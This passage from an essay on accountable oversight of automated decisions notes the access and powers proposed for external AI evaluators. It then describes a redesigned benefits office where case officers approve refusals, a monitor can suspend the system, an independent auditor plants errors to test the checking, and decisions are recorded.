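The people who read the records also need the power to act on them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to stop certain actions, such as a release above a stated level of capability, and to be paid from a shared fund so that no company can cut off their pay. Such powers do little if nobody uses them. Switzerland's financial regulator had concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

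### The benefits office, redesigned

The benefits office can combine these arrangements on a smaller scale. Its system still assesses 400 claims a day and gets 8 wrong. It would grant 300 and refuse 100, with four errors in each group. The law allows the system to grant claims automatically, but the office no longer lets it refuse anyone.

Una, who used to understand every file but could not stop a letter, is now one of four case officers. No refusal takes effect without an officer's consent. At ten minutes a file, the four can read 144 files a day: 100 proposed refusals, 36 randomly chosen grants and eight claims with planted errors. Nothing on the screen distinguishes them, so an officer can't assume that the system has proposed a refusal. The grants also keep officers familiar with ordinary claims. About one file in twelve contains an error, compared with one in 50 before, which should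 make officers more willing to believe they have found one.

Officers see the original payslip beside the program's figures. If they disagree with the system, they must point to something a colleague can check, such as a line on the payslip or a rule the system misapplied. This should lead them to overturn fewer correct decisions.

Ruth is now the monitor. She has had training and can open any document. She looks for patterns in the officers' corrections but doesn't decide claims, and she can suspend the system for any type of claim without asking permission. Paul still sets the rules, the tolerable error rate and the number of staff. Only he can restart the system after a suspension, and he must give written reasons. An auditor who does not work for Paul plants the errors and assesses Ruth's work, because Paul has a queue to clear and might prefer a monitor who rarely suspends anything.

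| | Single claims | Patterns | Rules, staffing and the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Una and three other case officers | Ruth | Paul |
| Role | Approver and accountable decision-maker | Monitor | Accountable decision-maker |
| Power | Grant or refuse the claim | Suspend the system for a type of claim | Change the rules, restart the system, hire staff |
| Forum | The tribunal | The auditor | The auditor and, through the minister, Parliament |
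| Record | Evidence seen, the system's proposal and the officer's reason | Corrections by type, planted errors caught and suspensions | Evidence, objections, decision, whether he can undo it, and results |

The office itself still answers to regulators for its statutory duties, and pays arrears to claimants whom it wrongly refused.

The new design needs five people instead of one, plus some of the auditor's time. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) shows that automating most cases can increase total human work once an organisation counts exceptions, checking, corrections and maintenance. Automation probably still saves work here, since reading every file would take eleven officers, but it saves less than it seemed to when one officer was assigned all 400 claims.

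Even perfect officers would miss three or four wrong grants a day, because nobody reads most of the grants. Paul has to defend that choice to the auditor. He can argue that a mistaken grant usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal, and that catching the rest would cost about seven more salaries.

The design is most likely to fail if claims rise. The officers have no spare time, so if refusals go up by half, Paul will want to drop the random grants and planted errors first. Claimants would not notice and the queue would shrink, but within months the office would no longer know how well its officers were checking. Paul therefore can't reduce the number of either without entering the change and any objection from Ruth in his record.

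When the payroll company changes its payslips in June, Una sees that the program has counted a pension contribution as wages. She grants the claim and records why. Another officer does the same the next morning. Ruth notices that the two corrections have the same cause, suspends the system for that company's payslips and lists the earlier decisions that relied on them. Some of those decisions awarded too little, and no officer had read them. Paul has to decide whether to reopen them. He records Ruth's evidence, the finance manager's objection to the cost, and his decision to reopen them all within a month.

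The claimant with the lodger also gets a better answer. Una can show her that the rent took her income over the limit, and a tribunal can check that Una applied the rule correctly. If the claimant objects to the rule itself, Una passes the objection to Paul, who must reply with the reason he recorded when he adopted the rule. If the reason doesn't convince her, she can take his letter to her member of Parliament.
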